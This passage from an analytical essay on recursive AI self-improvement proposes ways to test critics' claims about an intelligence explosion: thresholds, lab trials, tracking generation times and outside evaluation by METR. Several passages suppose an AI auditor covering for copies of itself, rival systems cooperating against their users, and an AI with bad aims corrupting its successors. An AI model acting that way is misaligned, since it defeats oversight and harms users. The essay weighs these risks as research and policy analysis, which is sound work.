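| 4 | Infinite | 3,200 |

After two years the two rules' results differ by about 2%, which is far too little to detect with current measures of AI, but only the first rule leads to an asymptote. Both rules leave out the generation time.

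Ord thinks measurement can still help. If doubling capability more than doubles the rate of improvement, he counts that as some evidence for an explosion, and if the rate less than doubles, as some evidence against. He would also look at whether these returns are rising or falling, and at how much shorter each round of improvement could become.

### A test for each claim

The table lists observations that would favour each side. The first two thresholds are existing predictions about AI, and those for compounding come from AI companies and forecasters.

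| Critics' claim | Would support it | Would count against it | Proposed threshold or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence has a low ceiling | AI draws level with the best humans in several fields and stays there for years | AI keeps increasing its lead over the best humans in fields with no maximum score | Metaculus projected that AI could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027 |
| Intelligence buys little power | Much better models still add little in laboratories and lose to people with a modest head start | AI greatly raises success in physical work, or wins from worse and worse starting positions | Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years |
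| Gains compound slowly | The pace levels off or falls as AI does more of the research | The pace keeps rising without faster growth in compute | Anthropic: a sustained doubling. OpenAI: five times the 2024 pace for several months. AI Futures Project: a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
| Power stays spread over many systems | Rivals match each advance within months, including advances in unreleased models | One developer's lead grows over several generations, or rival systems work together against their users | No agreed threshold |

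Testing whether a single mind's abilities have a ceiling requires measuring progress in more than one field. A stall in forecasting alone might only reflect how unpredictable events are. A similar stall in mathematics, programming and persuasion would be much stronger evidence for the critics, particularly if it lasted while developers kept increasing compute. Contests between systems are a good way to detect a stall because, unlike exams, they have no maximum score.

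A larger laboratory trial with current models would be the most useful next step for testing leverage. The success rate in the earlier trial was roughly 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%, researchers would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as before. Amodei's prediction about biology is harder to test because the 5 to 10 years it covers begin only when very powerful AI exists.

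Researchers could also borrow from odds chess by running simulated attacks on a company's network and varying the defenders' advantages, such as team size or hours of warning. They would measure the advantage at which the two sides win equally often. If that advantage grew with every generation of models, as it has in chess, leverage would be strong in cybersecurity. If it stayed the same while the models improved greatly on other tests, the critics would have a good case.

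### Measuring the loop

Compounding has the clearest thresholds, but people already disagree about whether Anthropic has reached one of them. According to Zvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have crossed its line for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of the November report and Anthropic's policy. Days later, Anthropic stated that its new model had probably not crossed it. METR's estimate is too imprecise to settle whether the pace has doubled. A usable threshold would also have to specify the comparison period and how long the doubling must last.

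A company also should not be the only judge of its own threshold. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's independence is also open to question. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the November report and that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic has promised to publish its own analysis of where it stands, which would at least let outsiders compare it with METR's.

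OpenAI's threshold would be harder to reach by accident. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, the highest level for self-improvement included AI that produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept this up for several months. In the blog post *2027*, therandomarchivist reports that OpenAI has placed its Astra 6.2 model one level lower. A fivefold speed-up would be well outside METR's current range and would show that AI had become far more than a useful assistant.

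Ord proposes that governments consider requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and the reinforcement learning that follows it. Release dates are a poor substitute. Todd notes that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. But the company may have developed these models at the same time. To measure the loop, outsiders would need to know when work on each model began and how much the previous model contributed to it.

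Naam's argument suggests also measuring how long AI can work on real research without help. If the 15-minute figure at OpenAI doubled every four months, roughly the recent rate on benchmarks, it would reach nearly five hours by the end of 2027 and a working month in the second half of 2029. Faster growth would seriously weaken Naam's view, as would a figure still below an hour at the end of 2027 for the view that AI will take over research that year.

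The forecasts that can be tested soonest come from the AI Futures Project, which produced "AI 2027". All its forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so an industry-wide pause would make them untestable. Zvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

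Building such a system still wouldn't prove that gains compound. Naam argues that even fully automated research could face returns that diminish too quickly for an explosion. The pace of research afterwards would decide the question. If AI replaced the researchers and the pace settled at, say, three times the old one, the critics would still be right about compounding. A developer could test this on a small scale by giving each new model the same chips and research problem, and checking whether each finds larger improvements than the last.

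### Testing for one mind or many

Because public rankings can miss a private lead, outside evaluators would have to compare several companies' internal models on the same date. If progress sped up, a lead that stayed at about three months would represent a much larger gap in capability. Fast progress by itself wouldn't show that power was becoming concentrated in one system. In "AI 2027", for example, China stays almost level by stealing the leading American model.

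Researchers could also test whether copies of a model act as one agent. They might plant the same misconduct in many tasks and ask an AI auditor to report it, after checking that the auditor can recognise it. If the auditor regularly protected copies of itself but reported models from other companies, that would count against the view that many instances check one another. If it protected other companies' models too, that would be the first direct support for Karnofsky's worry about cooperation between rival systems.

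### Does the difference matter?

Noah Smith doubts that it matters much whether progress is steady or explosive. He wrote, when introducing Naam's essay on his blog, that "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" either way. In November 2026 he added that AI had gone in about three years from being unable to add numbers reliably to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician, and that nobody calls this an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years if the current pace continues.

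Smith also thinks that if an explosion is possible, it will happen. Halving the pace of progress might delay it from 2028 to 2030, which he considers a small gain, and he doesn't believe anyone could stop progress completely.

He is right that steady progress isn't automatically safe and could lead to the same outcome. The argument for gradual disempowerment depends only on AI being able to do most people's jobs. But faster progress leaves people less time to notice a problem, test solutions and act on them. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. At 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models improve by about 3 points in that time. At ten times that pace, they would improve by about 32 points, more than three-quarters of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. By the time evaluators finished, their findings would describe systems that were long out of date.

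Ord gives further reasons why speed is dangerous. Self-improvement would probably accelerate AI capabilities more than safety research or public debate. Larger jumps between releases would give society fewer chances to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems cause. And a single AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Forethought adds that governments would face, in rapid succession, decisions that are hard to reverse, such as those about new weapons of mass destruction and the moral status of digital beings, and couldn't always leave these decisions to AI.

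Smith's argument also depends on the distinction. He accepts that slowing down might let safety research catch up if progress is steady, but thinks that in an explosion the research would immediately fall behind. A government that expected steady progress could therefore wait for clearer evidence and still gain something from a slowdown. One that expected an explosion would have to act before it began. An extra two years could be valuable then, given that the first reasoning models had only just appeared two years before Smith wrote.
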